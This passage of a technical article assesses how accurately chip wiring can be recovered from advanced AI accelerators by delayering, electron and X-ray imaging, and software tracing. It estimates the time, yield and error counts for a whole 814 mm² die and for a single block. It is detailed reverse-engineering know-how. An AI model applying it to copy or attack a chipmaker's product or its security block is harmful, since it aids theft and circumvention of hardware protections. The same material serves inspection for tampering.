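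DiBattista and colleagues decided when to stop by monitoring the ultraviolet light given off by material leaving the surface under the beam. The light's wavelengths depend on the material's composition, so one detector picked out silicon oxide and another picked out copper and tungsten. As the beam finished removing the isolation layer, the oxide signal fell and the tungsten signal appeared. They found that the process stopped very effectively on the first wiring layer, M0, which is a dense pattern of tungsten.

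The ZEISS microscope then imaged each exposed layer with many electron beams at once, which makes it much faster than an ordinary SEM. A published image of M0 shows a block of memory and the surrounding logic in an area of about 64 by 50 micrometres. The team used the memory as a benchmark because the correct layout of its repeating cells is easy to work out. The features of a 10 nm chip were close to the limit of the microscope's resolution, but individual vias were still clear. The M1 images show the copper wires and their vias sharply enough to align them with M0. In M2, the last layer shown, the wires were intact.

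On M2, the brightness varied from one metal line to another. DiBattista and colleagues say this makes it difficult or even impossible to extract the wires with conventional algorithms, but that AI methods showed much more promise in RAVEN's first attempts. A layer left intact by the milling can therefore still cause errors in the recovered circuit.

The other problem was that some areas eroded more slowly than their surroundings, especially decoupling capacitors, which store charge to steady the chip's power supply. Positive charge from the beam built up in them and slowed the milling. When the neighbouring logic was clean, the capacitors were still covered with material from the layer above, including remnants of transistor gates. The engineers added a source of electrons to cancel the charge, but the article shows no results from it. Accelerators draw large, rapidly changing currents, so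 their designers have good reason to use many such capacitors, often scattered among the logic.

DiBattista and colleagues call the method highly successful and say it can achieve nanometre uniformity over the full chip. Their images are good evidence that the process can expose the lowest layers cleanly, but the evidence for uniformity over the whole chip is thinner. They don't report the die area, number of samples, working time or preparation yield, and they include no map of the remaining thickness from edge to edge. The published M0 image would cover only 1/250,000 of an 800-square-millimetre die. They also say the process can continue through the rest of the wiring, but their images end at M2.

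### Small windows at 7 and 5 nm

Sharang and colleagues at the toolmaker Tescan used ion beams to reach the transistor contacts of a 14 nm-generation chip. With gallium ions, opening a window 20 micrometres wide took about 12 minutes. With xenon, they could open areas up to 200 micrometres wide, from the eighth metal layer down to the contacts, in under half an hour. The final surface's average roughness was below 10 nanometres, which is tolerable in a 30-nanometre layer but leaves little room for other errors. Gallium also lodges in the exposed layers and spoils most electrical measurements, so xenon is better for testing the transistors.

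Thermo Fisher Scientific, another toolmaker, offers automated delayering for 7 nm and 5 nm logic chips and shows a delayered area of 200 by 200 micrometres on an advanced chip. Kirby and Gu, who work for the company, show a 5 nm device at successive stages from the tenth metal layer down to the contacts. The aim was nanoprobing, in which an engineer touches individual contacts with very fine needles to measure single transistors. The beam therefore had to stop at the right layer without changing how the transistors underneath behaved. This is a stricter test than producing a clear picture, though the surrounding circuit can't run normally once its wiring is gone.

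These results show that wires at 5 nm are not too small or fragile to remove layer by layer. A window of this size is also large enough to be useful, since the cache array that SemiAnalysis measured in Huawei's Kirin processor would almost exactly fill one. Someone who has already located a small security block might need only a few dozen windows.

Covering a whole accelerator die would take 20,000 of these small windows. Delayering also gets harder as the area grows, because the same tilt produces a larger height difference. A slope of one part in 10,000 produces a difference of 20 nanometres across 200 micrometres and 2,600 nanometres across 26 mm. Thick upper copper and areas where wiring density varies also tend to come away unevenly, and a large area contains more of both. In a small window, the operator can watch one spot, correct the beam and start again elsewhere if the attempt fails.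 There appears to be no public demonstration of whole-die delayering at 5 nm or 3 nm, the generations used in current accelerators, so the 10 nm work and the small windows are each only partial evidence that it can be done.

### New transistors and power wiring on the back

Manufacturers are changing the structures that these methods were designed for. In a gate-all-around transistor, the gate surrounds thin horizontal sheets of silicon on every side instead of covering three sides of an upright fin. Kirby and Gu explain that failure analysts now need to narrow a fault down to a few transistors, or tens of nanometres, while optical methods resolve only hundreds of nanometres. Electron-beam probing has about ten times finer resolution. The new shape matters less for extracting a netlist, because a transistor's place in the circuit depends on its connections, not on how many sheets it contains.

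Power wiring on the back of the chip, which Intel introduced on its 18A process, is a larger change. Intel (2026) promotes it as a way to meet AI accelerators' rising demand for current. TechInsights' *Intel Core Ultra X7 358H Microprocessor* describes that chip as Intel's first high-volume consumer processor with both gate-all-around transistors and backside power, and TechInsights has examined its packaging.

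To build such a chip, the manufacturer removes nearly all the bulk silicon behind the transistors and puts metal layers in its place. The chip therefore lacks the starting point of the 10 nm experiment, a deep layer of silicon that a gas can strip away down to a flat oxide. An analyst working from that side has to mill through thick power wiring and stop just short of the transistors. Thick metal comes off unevenly, and the older backside approach left it until last, but here the analyst has to remove it first.

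The die may also face the other way, because the contacts to the package are generally on the power side. That side then points down, and a blank carrier wafer bonded over the signal wiring faces the cooler. Someone working from above removes the carrier, then reaches the coarse signal wires before the fine ones, as in traditional frontside delayering.

Semiconductor Engineering's *VLSI 2026* describes Intel's next process version, 18A-P, in which contacts reach transistors directly from the back as well as from the front. An analyst milling from the back will find metal plugs running up to the transistors.

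*Effective Fault Isolation Beyond 2nm Programmable Logic by Dynamic ELITE* (2025) describes a way to remove the power metal from a 2 nm chip and reach the active silicon through the vias that connect the two. The engineers first located the fault with a heat-sensitive camera, so they had a specific spot to target. Kirby and Gu recommend precise delayering with a plasma ion beam from either side of the die. Both methods are again for small areas.

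Moving power to the back might make circuit recovery easier in some ways. Power wires carry no logic signals, so an analyst could remove most of the backside metal without imaging every layer. The wires left on the front are mostly signals, which could make them easier to trace. Nobody appears to have published a test of this on a whole die.

### Imaging with X-rays instead of delayering

X-rays can pass through the wiring, so an analyst can image every layer without removing any. Ordinary X-ray lenses can't focus sharply enough to show the finest wires, so ptychography does without them. The sample moves in tiny steps so that the beam lands on a series of overlapping spots, and a detector records the pattern of scattered X-rays at each one. Because the spots overlap, a computer can work out a single image that fits all the patterns. It then combines images from many angles, as in a CT scan.

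The record X-ray resolution is 4 nanometres, achieved on a piece of a commercial chip from the 7 nm generation. The Swiss group that set it had reached about 15 nanometres in 2017, but further refinements hardly helped. According to the Paul Scherrer Institute's *New X-ray world record*, the group traced the problem to a slight wobble in the beam. They replaced each long exposure with many short ones, sorted these by beam position, and added together those that matched. The combined image was as bright as a long exposure but without the blur.

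The method's 4-nanometre resolution is easily fine enough to separate wires at N5's 28-nanometre pitch. The sample was less than 5 micrometres across, and if it was about as tall as it was wide, its volume was under 100 cubic micrometres. The imaging leaves the sample intact, but the researchers had to cut it out with a focused ion beam, which ruins the chip. An earlier study used a cylinder 10 micrometres wide from an Intel processor, and the researchers wrote in IEEE Spectrum (2022) that cutting it out was a destructive step that greatly simplified the work.

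Samples have to be small partly because of the depth of field, the thickness over which an image stays sharp. *High-resolution, Data-driven 3D X-ray Imaging of Microchips using Ptychography* (Aidukas, Phillips and colleagues, 2025) explains that depth of field shrinks with the square of the resolution, so going from 15 to 4 nanometres cuts it by a factor of 14. The paper's reconstruction method recovers at least a factor of ten.

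A flat chip is also hard to image when it turns edge-on to the beam, because the X-rays have to cross millimetres of material and few get through. Brookhaven National Laboratory's *Novel AI Method Sharpens 3D X-ray Vision* describes software that uses AI to fill in the missing views. This can improve the image considerably, but the filled-in views are inferred, so someone looking for a hidden alteration would need to know which details came from the measurements.

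Laminography reduces the problem by tilting the chip's rotation axis so that the chip never faces the beam edge-on. In 2019, the Swiss group mounted a full chip of the 16 nm generation, scanned an area of 300 by 300 micrometres at low resolution and then zoomed in on a circle 40 micrometres wide. The Paul Scherrer Institute's *3D imaging for planar samples with zooming* reports a resolution of 18.9 nanometres for the detailed scan, with no further sample preparation between the two scans. N5's finest wires are narrower than that, so a scan at that resolution could not separate them reliably.

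The detailed scan took about two days. Covering one 200 by 200 micrometre window would take at least 32 such scans, or more than two months. Covering an 800-square-millimetre die would take about 640,000 scans, or about 3,500 years on one instrument. Even if the process were ten thousand times faster, each die would take about four months, and the resolution would still be too low for current accelerators.

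Cutting up the die and imaging the pieces with the sharper method would take too long. Even with no waste between cuts, covering the die would require about 40 million cylinders, each 5 micrometres wide. Collecting the data for the 4-nanometre image took 40 hours. Physics Today's *Imaging advance enables 3D maps of the smallest microchips* (2024) reported that an upgrade of the Swiss synchrotron, the particle accelerator that produces the X-rays, could in theory reduce this to about an hour. At an hour each, 40 million cylinders would take more than 4,500 years.

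The upgrade is now in place. *Instrumentation for high-resolution 3D imaging via X-ray ptychography at the SLS* (Holler, 2026) describes new optics and a fast shutter to cope with the stronger beam, but still gives 4 nanometres as the achieved resolution. Aidukas and colleagues acknowledge that the technique is too slow for large-scale chip inspection. They plan to collect less data by exploiting the regular layout of chip features, which follow a few fixed directions.

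Laboratory X-ray sources are easier to access but far less capable. *Using a 4-megapixel hybrid photon counting detector* (2026) reports a scan of about 1,200 cubic micrometres of a 130 nm chip in 10 hours, down from 240 hours with an earlier detector. The instrument could resolve features of 160 nanometres, more than ten times as wide as the finest wires in N5, so it would suit the upper layers of an accelerator better than the lower ones.

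Newer work is improving the software as well as the instruments. *BeST* (2026) applied ptychography to a 40 nm microcontroller thinned from the back, and reconstructed a three-dimensional model directly from the X-ray measurements. The model's volume elements were 8.8 nm wide, though its resolution may be coarser. At Argonne National Laboratory, an AI agent used live ptychographic images to choose where to scan next and found the boundary between two regions of a chip, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *How do you map a microchip in real time?* (2026). Researchers often spend much of their time at a synchrotron looking for the right spot. This method could therefore make it much easier to study one small block, although the detailed scan of that block would take as long as before.

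## How preparation damage becomes errors in the recovered circuit

X-ray imaging is too slow for a whole die, so recovering the full circuit requires SEM images of delayered samples. Software first labels every pixel as wire, via or background, a step called segmentation, and then traces the wires and vias into a netlist. Karadağ and colleagues point out in *SoK*, their 2026 survey of the field, that most segmentation programs assume faultless images, which no laboratory can supply. Damage to the sample can therefore carry through every later step and cause a wrong connection in the netlist.

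### From physical fault to wrong connection

Suppose a signal travels from one gate along a wire, through a via to the next layer, and along another wire to a second gate. If a dust particle covers the via, the software does not connect the two wires, and the second gate appears to have no input. This error is called an open. If delayering leaves a scrap of metal between the wire and its neighbour, the software may read the two as one wire. This error is called a short, and the netlist then shows two gates driving the same signal. If delayering goes too deep, it removes part of the wire, which causes another open.

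The software can also mislabel an intact wire, because it relies on brightness. Surface residue makes a sample more likely to charge under the electron beam, which changes how bright it looks. In *SAMSEM*, Gehrmann, Ricker and colleagues (2026) traced some of their software's errors to dark shading around vias, which the software had labelled as background. In one of the shaded images, preparation had also torn out some of the vias, and in other images it had removed wires and left only their outlines.

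Poor alignment can cause errors even if the sample is perfect. In N5's finest wiring, a shift of 28 nanometres between two layers is enough to put a via on the neighbouring wire.

A dust particle hides more of a circuit as features shrink. Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips*, which describes work on four chips from the 90 to 28 nm generations, warns that a speck of dust or a hair on the 28 nm chip can hide a whole row of standard cells, the small ready-made blocks that each perform a simple logic function. The cell counts for these chips imply that a particle covering 100 square micrometres would hide about 22 cells on the 90 nm chip and about 150 on the 28 nm one. At N5's finest pitch, a particle 1 micrometre wide would span about 36 wires. Dust can also scratch the sample, and *Hardware Reverse Engineering* (Fyrbiak, Strauß and colleagues, 2017) warns that a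 single scratch can ruin it.

### Why pixel accuracy is misleading

Suppose a 1,000-by-1,000-pixel image shows 25 parallel wires, each 20 pixels wide with a 20-pixel gap beside it. Residue fills a 20-pixel length of one gap, and the software labels it as metal. Only 400 of the million pixels are wrong, so the image is 99.96 per cent correct, but two separate wires have become one. If there were no residue but the software drew every wire one pixel too thin on each side, 50,000 pixels would be wrong and accuracy would fall to 95 per cent, yet every connection would be right.

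Trindade and colleagues proposed a better measure in 2018, called electrically significant differences (ESD). It covers four kinds of error: opens, shorts, false positives (wires that the software reports but that don't exist) and false negatives (wires that it misses). The error rate is

ESD rate = (opens + shorts + false positives + false negatives) / number of wires

In the example, the residue causes one error among 25 wires, a rate of 4 per cent, and the thin wires cause none.

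Real images show the same pattern. Gehrmann and colleagues adapted a general-purpose segmentation model from Meta to chip wiring, using images of 48 metal layers from 14 chips with structure sizes from about 200 down to 20 nm. On new images of seven chips from its training set, the model labelled 97.2 per cent of pixels correctly, compared with 96.6 per cent for U-Net, a widely used neural network. Among 36,413 wires, however, the new model made 263 electrical errors and U-Net made 1,618. A version of the new model that worked only on small patches of each image had lower pixel accuracy than U-Net, at 95.4 per cent, but made less than a fifth as many electrical errors.

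Another version shrank the full images, many of which were at least 10,000 pixels wide, to 1,024 pixels across. At this lower resolution, neighbouring wires merged, and the number of shorts rose from 146 to 1,519.

| Test by Gehrmann and colleagues | Wires | Opens | Shorts | False positives | False negatives | ESD rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips seen in training | 36,413 | 27 | 146 | 59 | 31 | 0.72% |
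| Chips not seen in training | 15,153 | 531 | 170 | 104 | 33 | 5.53% |

The second row is closer to what an analyst with an unfamiliar chip would face, though poorer images account for some of the difference. The best of the older methods had an error rate of 22.25 per cent on unseen chips, so the software has improved greatly. The error rate also kept falling as the team trained on more chips, with no sign of levelling off.

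Even an error rate below 1 per cent matters, because a signal often crosses several layers. If a connection uses ten wires and each has an independent 0.72 per cent chance of error, the whole connection is recovered correctly about 93 per cent of the time. If the chance of error per wire is 5.53 per cent, that falls to about 57 per cent.

However, the errors are not independent. In the test on unseen chips, 12 of the 66 images contained at least 47 per cent of all the errors. Most connections would therefore be more likely to be recovered correctly than this calculation suggests, while those in a damaged area would be much less likely. Clustering also makes repair easier, since an analyst can concentrate on a few bad images. But a low average error rate for the whole chip doesn't help if the damage falls on the block the analyst needs.

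Gehrmann and colleagues measured errors only in wires, on the grounds that other methods detect vias reliably, so these rates leave out many of the connections between layers. People prepared and checked the labels used as correct answers, and in rare cases they couldn't tell whether two wires touched. On the familiar chips, one image accounted for 92 of the 263 errors because its labels were slightly misaligned with the wires. Without that image, the error rate on those chips would be about 0.5 per cent.

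Few other results allow a comparison, because many researchers still report pixel accuracy. *SoK* finds that the field has not widely adopted ESD.

### Tests against a known layout

A design file is a better standard than hand-made labels because it records what the manufacturer was supposed to build. The best-known test against design files is *Red Team vs. Blue Team* (2023), by Puschner, Moos and colleagues, which covers the four chips in the Bochum work. It tested whether inspection could reveal malicious changes made at a factory. The team couldn't alter finished chips, so Moos, who had designed the chips and had the original files, made ten changes to the files for each chip instead. The others then had to find the differences without knowing what or where they were.

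The team removed the silicon from the back and imaged the lowest layer, which contains the cells. Imaging about 6 square millimetres in total took roughly 146 hours in the microscope. In four of the ten changes per chip, the image showed a logic cell where the altered file had only filler. The team found all 16 of these across the four chips. In the other six, the image showed a different logic cell from the one in the file. The team found all of these on the three older chips but only three of the six on the 28 nm chip.

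The software also raised 517 false alarms among 3.41 million cells, 360 of them on the 28 nm chip. Debris or dust caused 161 of the 517. Researchers at Ruhr University Bochum suggested that working in a clean room and using a microscope designed for chips would improve the results.

Better images might have revealed the three changed cells that were missed, or the cells might have looked too similar to tell apart. With only six replacements at 28 nm, the true detection rate could plausibly lie between 12 and 88 per cent.

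In *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*, Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the same images. They aligned 50 copies of each type of cell and kept only the vias that appeared in most of them, so dust or noise in one copy had little effect. If the software detects a real via in 80 per cent of copies, and the failures are independent, a majority vote among 50 copies misses it about twice in a million times. The team then compared each cell with the resulting patterns and found every replacement.

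| Chip | Cells | Replacements found, 2023 | False alarms, 2023 | Replacements found, 2026 | False alarms, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 453,850 | 6 of 6 | 136 | 6 of 6 | 30 |
| 65 nm | 571,060 | 6 of 6 | 6 | 6 of 6 | over 5,000 |
| 40 nm | 917,819 | 6 of 6 | 11 | 6 of 6 | 16 |
| 28 nm | 1,467,851 | 3 of 6 | 343 | 6 of 6 | 91 |

Better software made up for poor images at 28 nm, but it did much worse on the 65 nm chip because it mistook bright spots in the images for vias. The older method, which compared the overall appearance of cells, coped well with the spots. Dorschel and colleagues recommend using both methods. They also say their method gave fewer false alarms on three of the four chips, but their counts show this for only two.

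Some errors would occur even with perfect preparation. At 28 nm, Dorschel and colleagues found five pairs of cell types with different functions but identical via patterns. Most pairs consisted of a buffer, which passes a signal on unchanged, and an inverter, which reverses it. Mistaking one for the other leaves every wire in place but changes what the circuit computes. Images of the lowest metal layer would probably not help much with such pairs, because the contacts are in the same positions. Images of the silicon's doping could distinguish some of them, but getting good ones across a whole die would be expensive and difficult.

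Both studies involved an easier task than recovering an unknown circuit. The design file gave the software each cell's expected position and type, and neither team had to trace the wiring through the metal layers. Success in these tests is good evidence that inspectors can check a chip against a trusted design, but much weaker evidence of how accurately someone could reconstruct an accelerator without one.

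### Catching errors in the netlist

An analyst without a design file can still find errors by checking the netlist against rules that every working circuit obeys. *Reversing the Clock* (Tommasone, Karadağ and colleagues, 2026) describes how a team that included TechInsights engineers did this on a commercial chip. Their software looked for signals with no source, which suggest an open, signals with several sources, which suggest a short, and gates that appeared to drive the power supply or ground. The team corrected those places in the layout, traced the signals again and repeated the process until the netlist stopped changing.

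They then traced the clock, the timing signal that every flip-flop (a cell that stores one bit) needs. This is also a check on the analysis, because any flip-flop without a clock must come from an error or a gap in it. The main clock network reached 1,290 of 1,346 flip-flops, or 96 per cent. The other 56 were in 50 separate fragments, mostly because of opens and shorts.

This was enough for the team, who wanted to understand how the designers had laid out the clock. But the chip was easy by current standards, made in a 450 nm process with only three metal layers. Its narrowest wires were about 395 nm wide, nearly 30 times the width of N5's finest. If errors remain on such a chip after professionals have corrected it over several rounds, an accelerator's first netlist will almost certainly contain many.

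Rule checks also miss any error that produces a valid circuit. For example, an inverter mislabelled as a buffer breaks no rule. A wire that loses its own source through an open and gains a neighbour's through a short also passes, because it still has exactly one source.

### Merging several samples

*SoK* concludes that perfect results require several samples of the same chip. Each step depends on the one before, and if a layer is ruined on one sample, that layer's data has to come from another.

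Extra samples also help when the damage isn't obvious. Two samples that disagree show the analyst where to look, and a third can settle the matter by majority vote. If each sample has an independent chance p of being wrong at a given place, the vote is wrong with probability

P = 3p² − 2p³

At Gehrmann and colleagues' rate of 0.72 per cent per wire, three samples would cut the error rate more than 40-fold, to about 0.016 per cent.

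Dust falls in different places on different samples, so voting should correct most of the errors it causes. Voting can't correct errors that recur in the same place on every sample. In the 10 nm experiment, material remained over the decoupling capacitors because of how they charged, and a second sample milled the same way would probably have the same residue. Cells that look alike on one sample also look alike on the others. If a tenth of the errors recur like this, three samples reduce the error rate only to about 0.085 per cent, and a hundred samples could not reduce it below 0.072 per cent. An analyst would do better to prepare one of the samples differently, for example by delayering it from the front instead of the back.

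Repeated blocks on a single die can partly replace spare samples. Dorschel and colleagues effectively did this with their 50 copies of each cell, and an accelerator also contains many copies of its larger processor cores. This does not help with a security block that appears only once on the die, so the analyst needs more chips.

Majority voting across samples is risky for inspectors looking for tampering. If one of three sampled chips contains a malicious change, the vote removes it as if it were damage. To catch such changes, inspectors would have to follow up every disagreement between samples, including the many caused by dust and residue.

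### From the published record to 5 nm

In *SoK*, Karadağ and colleagues reviewed 187 peer-reviewed papers, of which 87 deal with recovering netlists from physical chips. They plotted 40 publications by the smallest node studied. Most fall between 180 and 28 nm, generations that manufacturers introduced between 1999 and 2010. Four cover FinFET chips, at 22 nm or below, and none covers gate-all-around transistors. Another 39 papers don't disclose the node, so the number of studies on recent chips could be higher.

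Much of this work is also hard to check. The researchers found 30 published artifacts (software, images or other data released with a paper) and could reproduce the key results for seven. The failures came mainly from missing data and evaluation tools, so they don't show that the original results were wrong. Part of the problem is legal. Gehrmann and colleagues couldn't release their images of 13 of the 14 chips because of copyright, licences and the risk of legal action.

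The gap between public research and current manufacturing is a poor measure of what closed laboratories can do. Only 7 per cent of papers with industry affiliations and 10 per cent of those with defence funding or affiliations came with public artifacts, compared with 19 per cent of the rest, so the organisations with the best equipment share the least. Toolmakers have exposed the lower layers of 5 nm chips in small windows, and the RAVEN project imaged wiring at 10 nm. But the laboratories' secrecy isn't evidence that they have succeeded, and there appears to be no public ESD rate for a delayered 5 nm chip.

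Error rates from older chips aren't a reliable guide to error rates at 5 nm. Thinner layers leave less room for uneven removal, and a dust particle of a given size covers more wires. Dorschel and colleagues also expect cells to become harder to tell apart as they shrink, though they base this on one 28 nm cell library. But the finest wires on recent chips are more regular. If all the wires in a layer run in the same direction, software can treat any apparent link across a gap as probable residue.

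A small experiment could narrow this uncertainty. Gehrmann and colleagues have published their trained model, so a laboratory that already opens 200-micrometre windows in 5 nm chips could run it on images of those windows, label a sample of the images by hand and count the model's errors.

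## Calculating time, yield and errors for a die of 800 square millimetres

Nobody appears to have published the delayering of a whole accelerator die, so estimates of the time, yield and remaining errors have to be calculated, mostly from assumed inputs.

| Input | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Die area | 814 mm² | The H100's die |
| Pixel size | 4 nm | Assumed; gives 3 or 4 pixels across N5's finest wires |
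| Time per pixel | 100 nanoseconds | Assumed; published work ranges up to 800 |
| Imaged layers | 30 | Assumed; 15 metal layers and the vias between them |
| Success of each removal | 98% per 100 mm² | Assumed; no published measurement |
| Connections on the die | 10 billion | Assumed; one for every seven or eight transistors |
| Errors per connection | 0.72% or 5.53% | Measured per wire by Gehrmann and colleagues on older chips |
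| Time to correct an error | 30 seconds | Assumed |
| Cost of staff | $100 an hour | Assumed |

The success rate of each removal is the weakest input, and small changes in it have very large effects on the result.

### Imaging time

The number of pixels in one layer is

N = A / p²

where A is the area and p is the width of a pixel. For 814 square millimetres at 4 nm, N is about 5.1 × 10¹³, or 51 terabytes at one byte per pixel. A microscope with one beam that spends 100 nanoseconds on each pixel needs about 59 days per layer. With 91 beams working in parallel and never pausing, a layer takes about 16 hours. Thirty layers would take one beam 4.8 years and the 91 ideal beams 19 days, and would fill 1.5 petabytes.

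The assumed 100 nanoseconds is realistic but on the fast side. *Creating High-Resolution Multiscale Maps of Human Tissue Using Multi-beam SEM* used this setting with 61 beams and 10 nm pixels. *A Convenient All-Cell Optical Imaging Method Compatible with Serial SEM* used 800 nanoseconds at 4 nm. Both imaged biological tissue, whose signal differs from that of copper and insulator, so neither setting applies directly to a chip.

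*Multi-Beam Scanning Electron Microscopy for High-Throughput Imaging in Connectomics Research* (Eberle and Zeidler, 2018) explains that scanning faster makes the image noisier, because fewer electrons are collected from each pixel. A stronger beam compensates, but its electrons repel one another and blur the image. Using more beams avoids this trade-off, though each pause then leaves more beams idle. A 91-beam ZEISS microscope covers a hexagon of 165 by 143 micrometres at a time, so one layer of the die takes about 46,000 hexagons. At 100 nanoseconds per pixel, each hexagon takes about 1.2 seconds. If the stage needs another second to move and settle for each hexagon, the layer takes almost 13 hours longer.

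These overheads can be large. Eberle and Zeidler, who worked for ZEISS, report that 61 beams took 20 minutes to image about 3 square millimetres of mouse brain at 4 nm. Ideal beams would have needed five minutes. Some of the extra time was spent imaging the same places twice, because neighbouring tiles must overlap for the software to join them. The run produced 290 gigabytes, while 3 square millimetres should fill only about 190.

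In *Imaging a 1 mm3 Volume of Rat Cortex Using a MultiBeam SEM* (2016), Schalek, Lee and colleagues gave a working rate of 200 million pixels per second for 61 beams and 11 million for the fastest single beam. They expected to reach 250 to 300 million by damping the stage, spacing the beams further apart and replacing the microscope's autofocus with focus maps made optically. The manufacturer, ZEISS, gives even faster figures. Its *Speed revolution* lists about three hours per square centimetre at 3.5 nm for the current 91-beam model, half the time ZEISS gives for the previous one.

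| Basis | Million pixels per second | One layer | 30 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| One beam, 100 ns per pixel | 10 | 59 days | 4.8 years |
| 61 beams, Eberle and Zeidler | 156 | 3.8 days | 113 days |
| 61 beams, Schalek and colleagues | 200 | 2.9 days | 88 days |
| 91 beams, 800 ns per pixel | 114 | 5.2 days | 155 days |
| 91 beams, ZEISS | 756 | 19 hours | 23 days |
| 91 ideal beams, 100 ns per pixel | 910 | 16 hours | 19 days |

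Neuroscientists have completed an imaging project of almost this size. *A petavoxel fragment of human cerebral cortex reconstructed at nanoscale resolution*, by Shapson-Coe, Januszewski and colleagues, describes 1.4 petabytes of images of a cubic millimetre of brain, taken at 4 nm with 61 beams. The imaging took a year, according to Popular Science's *See the most detailed map of human brain matter ever created*. That is an average of about 44 million pixels per second, or 7 per cent of the ideal rate. A chip should go considerably faster, because the brain came in 5,019 separate slices, while a chip analyst would load the same die only 30 times.

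Pixel size matters more than any of these overheads, because imaging time is inversely proportional to its square. At 2 nm, every time in the table quadruples. The thick upper layers can be imaged with pixels larger than 4 nm. If ten layers need 4 nm pixels, ten need 8 nm and ten need 16 nm, the total time falls by 56 per cent, and the current ZEISS model would finish in about ten days. Some layers may take longer than average. *Two Countermeasures Against Hardware Trojans Exploiting Non-Zero Aliasing Probability of BIST* (2015) repeats an estimate that high-quality images of the contact layer, where the wiring meets the transistors, cost 16 times as much as images of a metal layer. One such layer among the 30 would raise the total by half.

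For a laboratory with an ordinary microscope, even 59 days per layer is optimistic. Puschner and colleagues at Bochum spent about 146 hours on 6 square millimetres of older chips, or 24 hours per square millimetre, compared with 1.7 in the model. At the Bochum rate, one layer of an accelerator die would take more than two years.

With a multi-beam microscope, imaging may no longer be the slowest step. If each removal takes a day, including cleaning, checking and moving the die between machines, thirty removals take longer than the 23 days of imaging, and the whole job takes just under eight weeks. Gehrmann and colleagues, who worked with much older chips, say that preparation and imaging can take weeks to months. If an analyst needs three dies, one can be in the microscope while the others are milled, so the work would take perhaps ten or eleven weeks rather than 24.

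### Yield

If each removal succeeds with probability q on 100 square millimetres, and damage strikes at random in proportion to area, the chance that n removals leave an area A undamaged is

Y = q^(nA/100)

with A in square millimetres. At 98 per cent, thirty removals succeed about 55 per cent of the time on 100 square millimetres. On 814, they succeed about 0.7 per cent of the time.

| Success of each removal, per 100 mm² | 1 mm² | 100 mm² | 814 mm² |
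|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 98.5% | 21% | 0.0004% |
| 98% | 99.4% | 55% | 0.7% |
| 99% | 99.7% | 74% | 8.6% |
| 99.9% | 99.97% | 97% | 78% |

An even chance of a perfect die requires a rate of about 99.7 per cent. No laboratory could confirm that rate from a few samples, so the published successes on small chips are consistent with almost any figure in the last column.

The yield of 0.7 per cent is the chance that a die has no damage anywhere in 30 layers. Under the same assumptions, a die has an average of only about five damaged places. How much they matter depends on what happens after the damage.

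Suppose each failure ruins a patch of 1 square millimetre. A pit usually carries down into the layers below, because the beam lowers its floor along with everything around it. Even so, the five patches would spoil only about 0.3 per cent of the total area imaged. A second die would fill the gaps unless a patch on one die overlapped a patch on the other, and the chance of at least one overlap is about 11 per cent. With three dies, the chance that at least one spot is damaged on all three is about 0.2 per cent.

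If each failure instead spoils one whole layer but leaves the next one usable, a die yields a given layer about 85 per cent of the time. Three dies then give a 90 per cent chance of at least one good copy of every layer, and four give 98 per cent.

If a failure instead ends work on the die, as a crack might, only a die that survives all 30 removals can supply the deepest layer. An analyst would need about 320 dies for a 90 per cent chance of getting one. Working from both sides would reduce this to about 70, with some dies supplying the upper 15 layers from the front and others the lower 15 from the back.

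The same 98 per cent can therefore mean three dies or 320. A description of a laboratory's failures would be at least as informative as a count of them.

Damage may not strike at random, either. Chip factories face a similar problem with manufacturing defects, which tend to cluster, and often use

Y = (1 + λ/α)^(−α)

where λ is the average number of defects per die and α describes the clustering, with smaller values meaning tighter clusters. With λ at 4.9 and α at 1, the yield rises from 0.7 to 17 per cent, because more of the damage falls on dies that are already spoiled. Some failures don't depend on area at all. A dropped die or a wrong setting ruins a small chip as easily as a large one, and if every failure were of this kind, the yield would be 55 per cent at any size.

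Other kinds of damage make results on large dies worse than the formula predicts. A broad ion beam, for example, removes less material at the corners than at the centre, and beyond some size every die will have ruined corners. Spare samples help only if the analyst centres the beam on a different part of each one.

### Errors

Even undamaged layers produce errors when software traces the wires. The expected number is

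E = e × C

where e is the error rate per connection and C is the number of connections. At the 0.72 per cent that Gehrmann and colleagues measured on familiar chips, 10 billion connections give 72 million errors. At the 5.53 per cent for unfamiliar chips, they give 553 million. The team's final model, trained on images from all 14 chips, had an error rate of 0.62 per cent, which would still leave 62 million. These are rates per wire, and many connections use several wires, so the true totals could be higher.

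An analyst would need an error rate below one in 10 billion to expect fewer than one error on the whole die. Most purposes don't require that. A competitor studying how a processor core is organised can tolerate many wrong connections, but a single one may mislead someone trying to simulate a security check.

*SoK* concludes that fully automatic recognition will remain unrealistic and that manual correction is unavoidable in practice. At 30 seconds each, 72 million corrections take 600,000 hours, or 300 working years. Taking a majority vote among three samples would cut the error rate to about 0.016 per cent if all errors were independent, leaving 1.6 million errors and nearly seven working years of correction. If a tenth of the errors recur on every sample, 8.5 million remain, and correcting them takes about 35 working years.

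The brain project had the same difficulty. Shapson-Coe and colleagues corrected the software's tracing of 104 nerve cells by hand and made roughly 640 to 760 corrections per cell, depending on how readily the software had joined fragments. Joining more fragments left fewer broken branches but more false links, much as a chip analyst can trade opens for shorts. The team thought a single laboratory couldn't feasibly check the whole data set and opened the work to outside volunteers. Chip wires are straight and follow known rules, so they should be easier to trace than nerve cells, but an analyst copying or attacking a competitor's product can't ask the public for help.

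Repeated cores and memory reduce the work on an accelerator, because a correction to one copy applies to all of them. If only a tenth of the connections are distinct, a single sample leaves 7.2 million errors, which would take 30 working years to correct instead of 300.

### One block instead of the whole die

Fyrbiak and colleagues note that an analyst can examine only a region of interest and ignore the rest of the chip. If that region is 1 square millimetre, the calculated time, yield and errors all change.

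| | Whole die (814 mm²) | One block (1 mm²) |
|---|---|---|
| Imaging, one beam, per layer | 59 days | 1.7 hours |
| Imaging, one beam, 30 layers | 4.8 years | 52 hours |
| Data | 1.5 petabytes | 1.9 terabytes |
| Chance of no damage | 0.7% | 99.4% |
| Errors at 0.72% | 72 million | 88,000 |
| Errors after a three-way vote | 1.6 to 8.5 million | 2,000 to 10,000 |

An ordinary microscope is now enough, since imaging thirty layers would take a month even at the slower Bochum rate. Correcting 88,000 errors would take one person about four and a half months, and a three-way vote would reduce this to between two days and two weeks. The 99.4 per cent yield is less reliable than it looks, because an analyst can still crack the die or miss the right layer, and a smaller block doesn't reduce those risks.

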